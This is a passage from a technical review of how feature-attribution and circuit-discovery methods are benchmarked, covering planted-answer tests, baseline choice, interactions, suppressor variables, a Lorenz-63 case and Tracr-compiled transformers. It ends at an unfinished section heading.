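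This happens because the gradient is a sum over all routes through the network on which every ReLU unit is active, and these routes differ between inputs. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half of the units in each layer are active for any input, and that a quarter are active for both of any two inputs. A unit that is active for the first input then has a one-in-two chance of being active for the second, so a route through L layers that is active for the first input is also active for the second with probability 1/2ᴸ. They proved that the correlation between the two gradients shrinks at the same rate, to about 0.03 after five layers and 0.001 after ten. It shrinks much more slowly in networks with skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged.

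This result applies to networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect. It also compares one gradient at two inputs, whereas speckle is a difference between neighbouring pixels of the same input. The circles-and-squares network has fewer than ten layers, so other causes probably contribute. Pooling is a likely one, because it passes a gradient back only to the largest value in each patch.

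Smooth Gradient, which is meant to remove such speckle, gave mostly negative values where Gradient gave mostly positive ones, and the signs were swapped in the second example. It adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the input, as large as the difference between frame and background, so the noisy copies probably looked nothing like the training images.

### Subtracting 1 from every pixel

The researchers next changed how the images were coded without changing any prediction. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues had introduced this experiment with handwritten digits in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017). Climate scientists make similar changes whenever they convert kelvins to degrees Celsius or replace raw temperatures with anomalies.

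After subtracting 1 from every pixel, frames have the value 0 and the background has the value −1. A unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of pixels plus a constant, the bias b. The subtraction lowers the weighted sum by the sum of the weights, so the researchers added that amount back:

b* = b + Σᵢ wᵢ.

Every unit then has the same activation as before, and the network gives the same predictions.

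A two-pixel example shows how the shift changes the explanations. The first pixel belongs to a frame and has value 1, and the second belongs to the background and has value 0. For a unit with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5, the total input is 2 × 1 + (−1) × 0 + 0.5 = 2.5. After the shift, the pixels are 0 and −1 and the bias is 1.5, so the total input is 2 × 0 + (−1) × (−1) + 1.5, which is again 2.5. Input×Gradient gives the two pixels 2 and 0 before the shift and 0 and 1 after it, so the frame pixel loses all its credit even though the unit's output is the same.

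In the full network, too, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and every LRP rule except LRP-comp/flat gave no credit to the body of the frames, and most of them highlighted only the outlines. These methods included LRP-comp, which had scored best. The maps were very similar for a new network trained on the shifted images, so the edited biases did not cause this result.

| Method | Correlation with the planted answer in the original examples | Map after the shift |
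|---|---|---|
| LRP-comp | 0.8 to 0.9 | no credit for the frames |
| LRP-comp/flat | about 0.7 | similar to the original |
| Input×Gradient and LRP-z | 0.5 to 0.6 | no credit for the frames |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.5 to 0.6 | no credit for the frames |
| Deep SHAP | 0.5 to 0.6 | similar to the original |
| PatternAttribution | about 0.4 | similar to the original |
| LRP-α1β0 and Deep Taylor Decomposition | 0.1 to 0.2 | no credit for the frames |

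The methods that failed all give zero credit to an input whose value is zero, whatever the network does with it. In the paper's example, a sum of cosines with every input at zero, each input contributes cos(0) = 1, but Input×Gradient and most LRP rules would credit none of them. LRP-comp/flat avoids this problem because it ignores pixel values in the lowest layers. Deep SHAP and PatternAttribution also avoid it because they account for the range of the training data, which shifts along with the image.

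This flaw did not show in the original design, and the researchers note that it even helped these methods. Background pixels had a value of 0 and a planted answer of 0, so any method that always assigns zero to a zero input got them right automatically. In the two examples above, the background makes up 89 and 86 percent of the pixels. The scores therefore depended partly on an arbitrary decision to code frames as 1 and background as 0.

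Integrated Gradients failed because of its baseline setting. The planted answer for the shifted images uses a blank image as its baseline, which is now −1 everywhere. The method still used zero, which now represents an image completely covered by frame. Kindermans and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients passed the test when they used the lowest pixel value as the baseline, since that value shifts with the data. Input×Gradient and LRP-z have no baseline setting to correct. But when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkered pattern to the images instead of a constant, and again adjusted the biases, the pattern appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps for both baselines.

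### From shapes to a simulated atmosphere

To see whether these problems also arise with climate data, the researchers used ClimateNet, a collection of daily maps from a climate simulation. Experts had marked tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of moist air, on the maps for 456 days. The researchers cut each map into six, which gave 2,370 images for training and 366 for testing. A convolutional network used two components of the wind and the amount of water vapour to predict whether an image contained no atmospheric rivers, one, or at least two. It was right 62 percent of the time.

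In this task, there is no known answer for which parts of the map the network used. The experts' outlines show where the rivers are, but the network may have used something outside them.

The researchers applied the same twelve methods to an image with two rivers. The network for this task is almost twice as deep as the first one, and the maps from Gradient, Smooth Gradient, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP-z were too noisy to interpret. LRP-α1β0 again gave every highlighted area the same sign. LRP-comp and Deep SHAP gave clearer maps, which highlighted winds along the two rivers. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* concludes that the network based its classification on those winds. That may be true, but the argument relies partly on plausibility, and a network that misclassifies 38 percent of images could easily be using something else.

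The failures did carry over. Noise got worse with depth, and LRP-α1β0 lost the signs. The ClimateNet comparison did not test the problem with zero inputs, but that problem follows from the formulas, so it must affect any network they apply to. The researchers had standardised the inputs, so a zero meant an average value, and Input×Gradient would always give an average wind an attribution of zero.

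The scores and rankings changed between benchmarks. Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients were among the best methods on the ocean maps, in the middle on the shapes and useless on the atmospheric rivers. Deep SHAP was level with them on the shapes but gave one of the clearer maps on ClimateNet. The two benchmarks differ in the type of network, its depth, the task and the form of the planted answer, so these results don't show which difference lowered the scores. A benchmark's finding that a rule cannot give inputs opposite signs is safer to rely on than a method's score of 0.8, because anyone can confirm the finding from the rule's formula.

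### Whether agreement between methods is evidence

Since no method was best everywhere, the researchers advise scientists to apply many methods and interpret the maps together, bearing in mind the weaknesses of each. Combining the maps without considering those weaknesses can mislead scientists. Nine of the twelve methods compute attributions, and in the shift experiment six of those nine gave the body of the frames exactly zero, so a scientist who took a majority vote among them would have wrongly concluded that the frames did not matter.

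The six were also not independent of one another. LRP-z duplicates Input×Gradient here, as it did in the first benchmark, and Deep Taylor Decomposition duplicates LRP-α1β0. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) compared seven methods on a small chaotic system and found that they fell into three groups according to their formulas, so several similar maps from one group provide little more evidence than one map.

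Agreement also depends on the network. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained networks with an extra penalty for disagreement between two explanation methods. On three datasets, this increased agreement on new inputs between those two methods and also among methods not used in the penalty. High agreement may therefore mean only that a network is easy to explain consistently, for example because it is nearly linear, and not that any one method would be reliable on another network.

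Averaging several maps does not solve the problem, because a poor explanation can obscure a good one. In *Fighting the disagreement in Explainable Machine Learning with consensus* (2023), a plain average missed one of three inputs known to matter in a synthetic dataset, while an average weighted by the models' accuracy and confidence found all three.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement between methods is informative only if they are meant to compute the same quantity. A user should first check that the methods explain the same output and share a baseline and a way of representing missing inputs, and then estimate how much of the difference is numerical error. If a real difference remains, at least one method is wrong. Agreement is better evidence when the methods work in different ways, because they are less likely to make the same mistake. A match between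 LRP-comp and Deep SHAP is therefore better evidence than one between LRP-comp and LRP-z. Even this evidence is limited on ClimateNet, where a shared result could not be checked against the truth.

### Scoring explanations without a planted answer

In *Finding the right XAI method*, Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) doubt that benchmarks can supply the true explanation of a trained network, because the network may not use its inputs as the testers intended, and because methods with different definitions would each need a different ground truth. They instead measured five properties that a good explanation should have.

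Their networks received a map of annual temperatures from a climate simulation and predicted its decade. One network was fully connected and the other convolutional. For each measure, Bommer and colleagues converted the results to a skill score:

skill = (score − score of a random map) / (perfect score − score of a random map).

A random map therefore gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. The table gives the results for the fully connected network.

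| Property | What the researchers measured | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | how little the map changes when they add slight noise to the input | 0.85 to 0.93 for every method |
| Faithfulness | whether overwriting highly ranked cells changes the prediction | up to 0.6 for Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP-z; lower for sensitivity methods |
| Randomisation | how much the map changes when they disturb the network's weights | 0.58 to 0.99, highest for sensitivity methods |
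| Complexity | how far the map concentrates on a few cells | at most 0.47 |
| Localisation | how many of the top-ranked cells lie in a chosen region | low for every method |

No method did best on every property. Attribution methods did better on faithfulness, and sensitivity methods did better on randomisation, so the choice of method depends on which properties a user needs. For the fully connected network, Bommer and colleagues chose LRP-z and suggested adding a sensitivity method to show other aspects of the prediction.

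Some of these results reflect the measures more than the methods. Overwriting a cell tests its contribution, so sensitivity methods are at a disadvantage on faithfulness, as Bommer and colleagues acknowledge. Their first measure of faithfulness gave every method positive skill, but their second gave sensitivity methods negative skill. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives a general account of such conflicts. The measures all test whether an explanation's claim about the model is correct, but they differ in how they define the claim, which altered inputs they use to check it and how they combine the results.

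Localisation has a more basic problem, which is that a low score is ambiguous. The chosen region was the North Atlantic, where a patch of cooling is a recognised sign of climate change. The methods may have missed this region, the networks may not have relied on it, or, as Bommer and colleagues suspect, the researchers may have drawn its borders badly.

The two approaches gave different results for LRP-comp. It matched the planted answer best on the circles and squares. On the convolutional climate network it was the most robust method, but it was less faithful than the other leading attribution methods. The two studies used different networks and tasks, and overwriting cells has the weaknesses of any deletion test, so the results don't show which assessment is right. They do suggest that a user should not choose LRP-comp based on the planted-answer benchmark alone.

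Some checks that don't use a planted answer are useful mainly for catching errors. *GeoXplain* (2026) reports that attribution maps for Aurora, a large weather-forecasting network, passed both the completeness check and the test with randomised weights. The paper treats passing as necessary, but not as proof that a map is scientifically valid.

Robustness may not always be desirable. Higgs and colleagues point out that in many physical systems a tiny disturbance can have a large effect, for instance near a tipping point. If a slight change in today's weather would send a storm down a different track, a correct explanation of the forecast should change too, and a robust one would be wrong. This objection is much stronger for networks that forecast the weather than for the task that Bommer and colleagues chose, where a little noise should rarely change the decade to which an annual temperature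 map belongs. The robustness measure also gives a perfect score to a method that returns the same map for every input.

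## Which question the reference answer answers

A planted answer is correct only for the question the testers had in mind. On the ocean maps, the question was how much each cell added to the output compared with an average ocean. A method that uses another baseline, or that describes the network when the planted answer describes the data, can score badly even if its result is correct for the question it addresses.

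### One prediction, four baselines

In a linear model with weights wᵢ, the contribution of input i relative to a baseline is

wᵢ(xᵢ − baselineᵢ).

Suppose a model averages the temperatures of two regions, a tropical one at 26°C and a northern one at 4.8°C, and outputs 15.4°C. Relative to a baseline of 0°C, the tropical region contributes 13 degrees and the northern one 2.4. If the baseline is instead an earlier climate, with the regions at 25.4°C and 2.8°C and an output of 14.1°C, the tropical region contributes 0.3 degrees to the difference and the northern one contributes 1. The ranking reverses even though the model and its input are the same.

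Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, showed this effect in a neural network. They used 80 simulations of the years 1850 to 2100 from one climate model. The network received a 10,512-cell map of one year's temperatures from a single simulation and estimated that year's global temperature averaged over all 80 simulations. The average cancels chance fluctuations such as El Niño, so the network had to recognise the warming that all the simulations share. On simulations kept out of training, its average error was 0.068°C.

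They then explained a single prediction, 15.4°C for the year 2022, relative to four baselines.

| Baseline | Network's output for the baseline | Difference to attribute | Regions with the largest attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0°C | +15.4°C | most of the globe between 55°S and 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | the Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, the Southern Ocean, the North Pacific |
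| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | the North Pacific and the Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | the Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, the Southern Ocean, the North Pacific |

Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP gave almost identical maps whenever they shared a baseline, so the differences between the rows come from the choice of baseline, not from errors by either method. Using a zero baseline amounts to asking why the Earth is not at freezing point, and the answer is mostly the warmth of the tropics and subtropics. Using the 1850–1880 baseline amounts to asking what distinguishes 2022 from the early industrial period, and here the Himalayas matter a great deal, though they matter little with the zero baseline. A scientist who wanted to study global warming but left the baseline at zero, a very common choice, would look at the wrong regions.

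Mamalakis and colleagues therefore advise using the same baseline for every method in a comparison. Input×Gradient and the usual LRP rules always use zero, so a benchmark with any other baseline will penalize them for the difference.

### Dividing a joint effect

Choosing a baseline determines the correct attributions for an additive function, but not for one whose inputs interact. For example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ has an output of 6 at the point (2, 3), and a baseline of zero doesn't determine how to divide that 6 between the two inputs.

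In Integrated Gradients, the slope for x₁ is x₂, which rises from 0 to 3 between the baseline and the input and averages 1.5. Multiplying by the change of 2 in x₁ gives 3. The average slope for x₂ is 1, and multiplying by the change of 3 in x₂ also gives 3. For Shapley values, adding x₁ first changes nothing, because x₂ is still zero, while adding it second raises the output by 6. The average is 3, and the same holds for x₂. Occlusion gives each input 6, because resetting either one to zero removes the entire output, so its attributions add up to 12, twice the output.

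None of these is a miscalculation. Occlusion correctly reports what would happen without each input, while the other two methods divide a fixed total. The baseline matters here as well:

| | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in output | 6 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Shapley values | 3 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Occlusion | 6 and 6 | 3 and 4 |

The size of the interaction also depends on the starting point. Starting from (1, 1), raising x₁ alone adds 1 and raising x₂ alone adds 2, so only the remaining 2 depends on raising both. Starting from zero, the whole 6 depends on raising both.

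Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, showed that many methods differ mainly in how they divide such effects. In their example, a network recognises a study room by computing

3 × book + 2 × book × desk × lamp,

where each input is 1 if the object is present and 0 if not. With all three present, the output is 5. Shapley values give the book 3⅔ and the desk and lamp ⅔ each. Occlusion gives them 5, 2 and 2, counting the joint effect three times. Deng and colleagues propose that a faithful method should credit each input with all of its own effect, and should divide a joint effect exactly once, among the inputs that produce it. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients satisfy these principles and occlusion does not.

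However, the principles do not determine a single correct division. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, consider the function x₁¹⁰⁰x₂. At (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, Shapley values give each input half of the output. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ 100/101 and x₂ 1/101, because x₁ appears in the product a hundred times. Both divisions add up to the output, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn conclude that the choice depends on the user's goal. Some methods avoid the choice by reporting the joint effect of a pair separately, although its size still depends on the baseline.

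A tester who plants a function with interactions must therefore also choose a definition of correct attribution, and that choice favours methods that use the same definition.

### The data or the trained model

A planted answer can describe either the process that generated the data or the model trained on them. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues draw this distinction and choose the model, even if it has learned a spurious rule. Their correct importance for a part S of the input x is

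f(x) − f(x without S),

where f is the trained model. In the bird test, removing a part means replacing it with background. The bird dataset they adapted was designed with this in mind. Its training images include birds with missing parts, so a wingless bird is not a strange input, as it would be in an ordinary deletion test.

The result is a true statement about the model, but it uses occlusion's definition of importance. In the study-room example, this formula would give 5, 2 and 2, so the book gets 56 percent of the total. A correct calculation of Shapley values gives the book 73 percent, so it would lose points. Their three-input case, where the removal is a single small step, favours sensitivities instead.

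In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that which kind of truth is more useful depends on the application. They compare an interventional version of Shapley values, which fills in missing inputs without regard to those present, with an observational version, which infers them from the correlations between inputs.

In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. The observational version also gave credit to body mass index, which is correlated with the model's inputs but was not one of them, while the interventional version gave it none.

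In a second experiment, a model predicted whether borrowers would default. The researchers set each applicant's inputs to their average values, starting with those that an explanation ranked highest, and the predicted risk fell much faster under the interventional ranking. This was bound to happen because, in a linear model, the interventional value wᵢ(xᵢ − averageᵢ) is exactly how much the output falls when the input is set to its average. The experiment shows what the interventional version is good for, but it is not independent evidence that it is better.

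A third experiment was a known-answer test about the data. It used measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and defined an artificial drug response as the summed activity of 40 randomly chosen genes, plus noise. The model fitted to these data was a linear one that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. The observational version found more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to genes that the model had left out. A biologist looking for genes to study would prefer that result, even though it misdescribes the model.

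### Inputs that help without being informative

The two kinds of truth conflict most clearly over suppressor variables, which improve a prediction although they are statistically unrelated to its target. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives a minimal example. The target z is either 1 or −1. One input is x₁ = z + η, where η is random noise, and the other is the noise alone, x₂ = η. On its own, x₂ is useless for predicting z, but the model x₁ − x₂ cancels the noise and recovers z perfectly.

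If z is 1 and η is 0.5, the inputs are 1.5 and 0.5. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and baseline Shapley values all give 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂. These attributions are correct for the model, but if the question is which inputs carry information about z, x₂ should get zero.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that most uses of attribution depend on the question about information. They propose a minimum requirement called the statistical association property, which says that a method may give an input non-zero importance only if the input is statistically associated with the target. Gradients, LRP, Integrated Gradients, LIME and common versions of Shapley values all violate it.

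In one of their examples, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model needs a patient's age to judge whether a reading is high. A doctor who sees a nonzero attribution for age might wrongly conclude that the disease is more common at some ages. Similarly, an attribution cannot show whether a hiring model uses an applicant's sex to discriminate or to remove the effect of sex from another input.

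A deletion test does not reveal the problem, because removing a suppressor makes the predictions worse. The twelve uninformative inputs in Hooker and colleagues' experiment were suppressors too.

It is even unclear what it means for a model to "use" a suppressor. If the noise η rises by 1 in the world, x₁ and x₂ both rise by 1 and the output of x₁ − x₂ stays the same. If a tester raises x₂ alone by 1, the output falls by 1. For this reason, Haufe and colleagues question the whole notion of a model using an input. Interventions on the model's input, such as removing a bird's wing from the picture, measure the effect of the tester's kind of change.

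Several benchmarks plant answers about the data to detect this kind of credit. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines an important input as one statistically dependent on the target, and reports that many popular methods did poorly by that standard. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) extends the approach to images in which the class depends nonlinearly on small shapes made of four squares. The correct explanation is the location of the shapes.

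One remedy, called Pattern, replaces each weight in a linear model with the covariance between the corresponding input and the model's output. In the example, the output is z, so x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extended the idea to nonlinear models by first fitting a linear model around each prediction. This method consistently beat others on *XAI-TRIS*. The comparison involved extensive tuning of settings, which is possible only where the correct answer is known.

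Martin and Haufe (2026) point out in *cc-Shapley* that examining inputs one at a time can miss inputs that matter only in combination. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each 1 or −1 at random, and the target is their product. Neither input alone is statistically related to the target, but together they determine it. Pattern would give both inputs zero. The statistical association property, read literally, would also forbid crediting either, so it cannot fully define the correct answer when inputs interact.

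Martin and Haufe instead use knowledge of cause and effect. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test, and the measured blood glucose is

85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise,

where diabetes is 1 for patients who have it and 0 for the rest. Consider a reading of 130. After 20 grams of carbohydrates, the formula predicts 93 for a healthy patient and 133 for a diabetic one, so the reading suggests diabetes. After 100 grams it predicts 125 and 165, so the same reading suggests health. Observational Shapley values therefore associate a large breakfast with a lower probability of diabetes. That is sound reasoning about the diagnosis, but a reader could easily take it to mean that a large breakfast protects against the disease.

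Their version of Shapley values gives breakfast no credit, because it treats the glucose level as something an experimenter has set rather than as evidence about its causes. To calculate these values, a user must know which variables cause which. The designer of a synthetic case always knows this, but users generally cannot learn it from observational data alone.

Crediting a suppressor is therefore an error only when the planted answer is about the data. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) report results in *Feature salience* that are harder to excuse. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, 80 percent of dog pictures and 20 percent of cat pictures had a translucent watermark, so the watermark was a useful clue. In the second, half the pictures of each animal had one, and in the third none did.

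The first group of networks clearly relied on the watermark. On a measure of accuracy where guessing scores 0.5, they scored 0.92 on test pictures with the same pattern but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The second group scored 0.89 on both. An explanation should show this difference whether it is meant to describe the data or the model.

Clark and colleagues measured how much importance five attribution methods gave to the watermarked area. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45 percent of the variance in that measure, while the network's training condition explained at most 3 percent. Even for networks that had never seen a watermark in training, the maps highlighted it and resembled the output of an edge detector.

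Some of that highlighting may be accurate, since an unfamiliar watermark can still affect a network's output. The researchers also took absolute values before averaging, so pixels that push the prediction in opposite directions counted as much as pixels that all push towards "dog". This could hide part of the difference between the networks. Still, an auditor who used these maps in the usual way could not have told which networks had learned the shortcut.

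### A chaotic system with three reference answers

Because the planted answer depends on the question, Higgs and colleagues derived three answers from the same physical equations and compared every method with all of them.

They used Lorenz-63, a simplified model of convection that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963. Its state has three variables, which obey

dx/dt = 10(y − x)
dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
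dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z.

The state traces a butterfly-shaped path, circling one wing, or lobe, for a while and then crossing to the other. Two nearby states usually stay close for a while on a lobe, but in the corridor between the lobes, a tiny difference in x or y can send them to opposite sides.

The researchers trained a network with three hidden layers to take the state at one moment and predict it 0.25 time units later. The training, validation and test data came from a simulation of 200,000 steps. The network's R² on the test data was 0.9999.

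The reference answers come from the tangent-linear model, which describes how tiny disturbances grow. Differentiating the right-hand sides of the equations gives the matrix

A =
[ −10, 10, 0 ]
[ 28 − z, −1, −x ]
[ y, x, −8/3 ],

and a small disturbance δ changes at the rate dδ/dt = Aδ. Following one disturbance in each variable along the true path for 0.25 time units gives a matrix J with nine entries. The entry Jⱼᵢ is the derivative of the future value of variable j with respect to the present value of variable i. Weather forecasters already use such models to trace how errors grow. The calculation doesn't involve the network at all, so J describes the system and not what the network has learned about it.

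Higgs and colleagues then applied the formula of each family of methods to J:

| Reference | Value for output j and input i | Methods it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Jⱼᵢ | Gradient |
| State-weighted | xᵢJⱼᵢ | Input×Gradient and three LRP rules |
| Path-integrated | (xᵢ − baselineᵢ) × the average of Jⱼᵢ on the line from the baseline | Integrated Gradients and Shapley values |

They compared the seven methods with these references at 500 states. The sizes of the attributions correlated with those of the matched reference at 0.86 to 0.99, except for LRP-α1β0, which discards negative signals. With a mismatched reference, the correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33. A tester who had derived only the first reference would have concluded that Integrated Gradients was a poor method, and one who had derived only the third would have concluded the same about the gradient.

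Other measures showed the difference less clearly. The methods agreed with their matched reference about the sign of an input's effect in 90 to 100 percent of cases, but also agreed with a mismatched one in 65 to 76 percent. The researchers also checked whether each method found the most influential of the three inputs, which a random guess would do a third of the time, and whether it ranked all three correctly. They recommend reading the four measures together.

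The methods' high matched scores are less impressive than they may seem, because each reference uses the same formula as the methods it matches, with the system's derivatives in place of the network's. For the gradient, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients, the score therefore mainly measures how closely the network's derivatives follow the physics.

The baseline had a large effect here too. With the average state as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gave the two lobes roughly equal importance. With the baseline at the far edge of the left lobe, importance fell almost to zero near the baseline and grew towards the right lobe. When Shapley values were computed by filling in missing inputs from real states close to the one under study, the pattern resembled the gradient's, so the choice of baseline can turn an attribution into something close to a sensitivity.

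### Good forecasts with the wrong derivatives

The methods often agreed least with the physics where the forecasts were best. For each state, Higgs and colleagues calculated how unevenly the system stretches disturbances in different directions. This unevenness is high in the corridor and low on the lobes. For six of the seven methods, disagreement with the matched reference fell as unevenness rose, with rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.80. Forecast errors rose with unevenness, but the correlation was only 0.23, so the pattern has many exceptions.

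A network with an R² of 0.9999 can still have poor derivatives in places, because it was trained to match the function's values, not its slopes. If a network computes the right function plus a ripple of 0.01 sin(100x), its output is never off by more than 0.01, but its slope can be off by as much as 1.

Higgs and colleagues explain the difference between the regions by how much a forecast depends on the derivatives. On a lobe, small disturbances stay small, so a network can respond to them wrongly and still forecast well. In the corridor, a disturbance in the most sensitive direction can decide which lobe the state enters, so a network that had not learned this direction would make large errors during training. Forecasts in the corridor are still worse than on a lobe, because chaos magnifies the small errors that remain.

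The training data may also contribute. Its states lie close to a thin, butterfly-shaped surface, so it includes almost no examples just off that surface, and the network's derivatives in the direction away from it could be wrong without affecting the forecasts. Correlated cells caused the same problem in the ocean benchmark.

Part of the pattern could also come from how the researchers measured disagreement, as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two sets of values. Suppose the true derivatives in two directions are 10 and 1, and the network's are 10 and 0. The disagreement is 0.005. If the true derivatives are 1 and 1 and the network's are 1 and 0, the disagreement is 0.29, although the absolute error is the same. When one direction dominates, as in the corridor, errors in the other directions barely increase the disagreement.

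Software computes a network's derivatives exactly, apart from rounding, so a gradient that differs from J correctly shows that the network responds to its inputs differently from the real system. Higgs and colleagues warn that explanations can be least reliable where a forecast is best. This warning applies only when the explanations are used to describe the physics, and they may still describe the network accurately. LRP-α1β0 can misdescribe the network itself, because it discards negative signals no matter how well the network has learned the system.

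Testers can separate the two kinds of error by adding a reference computed from the network itself. For a sensitivity, they can change one input slightly, run the network again and compare the change in its output with the explanation and J. If the explanation matches the network but not J, the network has learned the wrong response. If the explanation matches neither, the method is at fault or measures something other than sensitivity.

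## Transformers built to contain a known circuit

Language-model researchers can close the gap between the planted answer and what a network learns by writing the network's weights themselves.

### From a program to weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that builds transformers containing a known circuit. The compiler takes programs written in RASP, a language whose instructions correspond roughly to the parts of a transformer.

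A transformer alternates between attention layers and feed-forward layers. An attention layer contains one or more heads, and each head moves information to a token from other tokens by taking a weighted average over them. A feed-forward layer processes each token's activations separately. RASP's counterpart to a feed-forward layer is an element-wise operation, which applies the same function at every position. For attention, RASP has a "select" operation, which specifies the positions each position attends to, and an "aggregate" operation, which averages a variable over those positions.

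The paper's main example is a three-line program that computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The table shows how it runs on the input "x a c x".

| Line of the program | Result for "x a c x" | What Tracr builds |
|---|---|---|
| `is_x = (tokens == "x")` | 1, 0, 0, 1 | a feed-forward layer |
| `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` | each position selects itself and all earlier ones | the attention pattern of a head |
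| `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | the average that the head writes |

At the third position, for instance, the head averages 1, 0 and 0 and gets 1/3.

Tracr compiles the program in six steps. It first builds a graph of which variables depend on which. It then lists the values each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and input length are limited.

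In the third step, Tracr translates each operation separately. The feed-forward layer for `is_x` writes 1 if the token is x and 0 otherwise. The attention head scores every pair of positions and converts the scores into weights proportional to their exponentials. Tracr makes the scores of selected positions about 100 higher than the rest, so the selected positions share practically all the weight equally.

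Next, Tracr assigns the operations to layers. The head uses `is_x`, so the feed-forward layer that computes `is_x` must come before the head. But Tracr's networks always begin with an attention layer and end with a feed-forward layer, so this one has four layers, and the first and last do nothing. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that compiled networks often have more layers than necessary.

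In the fifth step, Tracr gives every variable its own direction in the activations, which is at right angles to all the others and reserved for that variable throughout the network. The example uses 14 directions: 12 for the input, one for `is_x` and one for `frac_prevs`. Finally, Tracr writes out the weight matrices.

### Finding a circuit and scoring it

Most methods for finding circuits rely on activation patching, in which a researcher runs a network on one input but replaces some of its activations with those from another, counterfactual input. In the example, the output at the last position is 1/2 for "x a c x" and 1/4 for "a a c x". If the researcher runs the network on the first input but gives the working feed-forward layer its activations from the second, the output falls to 1/4, which shows that the layer matters. If the researcher patches an idle layer instead, the output stays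 at 1/2.

Circuit discovery applies this idea to the whole network. Researchers draw the network as a graph, with heads and feed-forward layers as nodes and the signals between them as edges, and search for the small part that produces a behaviour. Patching every edge separately takes one run per edge, which is slow in a large model. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates the effect of every edge at once:

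estimated effect = (a − a′) × ∂m/∂v.

Here a and a′ are the sending component's activations on the original and counterfactual inputs, v is the input to the receiving component, and m is a measure of the network's answer. This is Input×Gradient with the counterfactual as the baseline, and it has the same weakness. A variant called EAP-IG averages slopes at several points between the two inputs, as Integrated Gradients does.

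With a compiled network, testers can count a method's mistakes. The example has six nodes (the input, four layers and the output) and 15 possible edges. Four of these edges are in the circuit: from the input to the working feed-forward layer, from that layer to the working head, from the input to the head, and from the head to the output. Suppose a method returns five edges, three of them correct. It has missed one edge and wrongly included two, so its recall is 3/4 and its precision is 3/5. Its false positive rate is 2/11, because 11 edges lie outside the circuit.

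The edge from the input to the head is especially easy to miss. The head uses it only to read the tokens' positions, which are the same in any two inputs of equal length, so patching the edge between such inputs has no effect. Whether a method can find an edge therefore depends partly on the counterfactual input.

Most methods rank edges and leave the cut-off to the user. Testers usually summarise the ranking by AUROC, the probability that a random edge from the circuit ranks above a random edge from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. If the circuit is small, the AUROC can be high even when the top-ranked edges are all wrong. For example, in a network with 1,000 edges, 10 of them in the circuit, the AUROC is 0.95 when the circuit's edges rank 51st to 60th.

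### Why compiled networks may be too easy

In *INTERPBENCH* (2024), Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues object that compiled networks differ greatly from trained ones. Most weights and activations in compiled networks are zero, and there is no superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. A method could do well on a compiled network by finding the few nonzero components, then fail on a trained network, where almost everything is slightly active. A method that works on trained networks could also fail on compiled ones, because it may depend on properties that only trained networks have.

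Lindner and colleagues acknowledge most of this and call success on compiled networks a minimum bar. They also note that RASP cannot express the probabilistic computations common in language models, such as making a word somewhat more likely because of the preceding text.

They tried to make their networks more realistic by training a single matrix to squeeze the activations into fewer dimensions, leaving the other weights fixed. The example program worked essentially as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. For a program that sorts numbers, the compressed network was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs no longer matched those of the original, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. The original network used a separate direction for each target position, and the compressed network seemed to encode the position as a single numerical value instead. The original program still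 predicted the output, but it no longer correctly described how the network stored this variable.

### Training a network to follow a circuit

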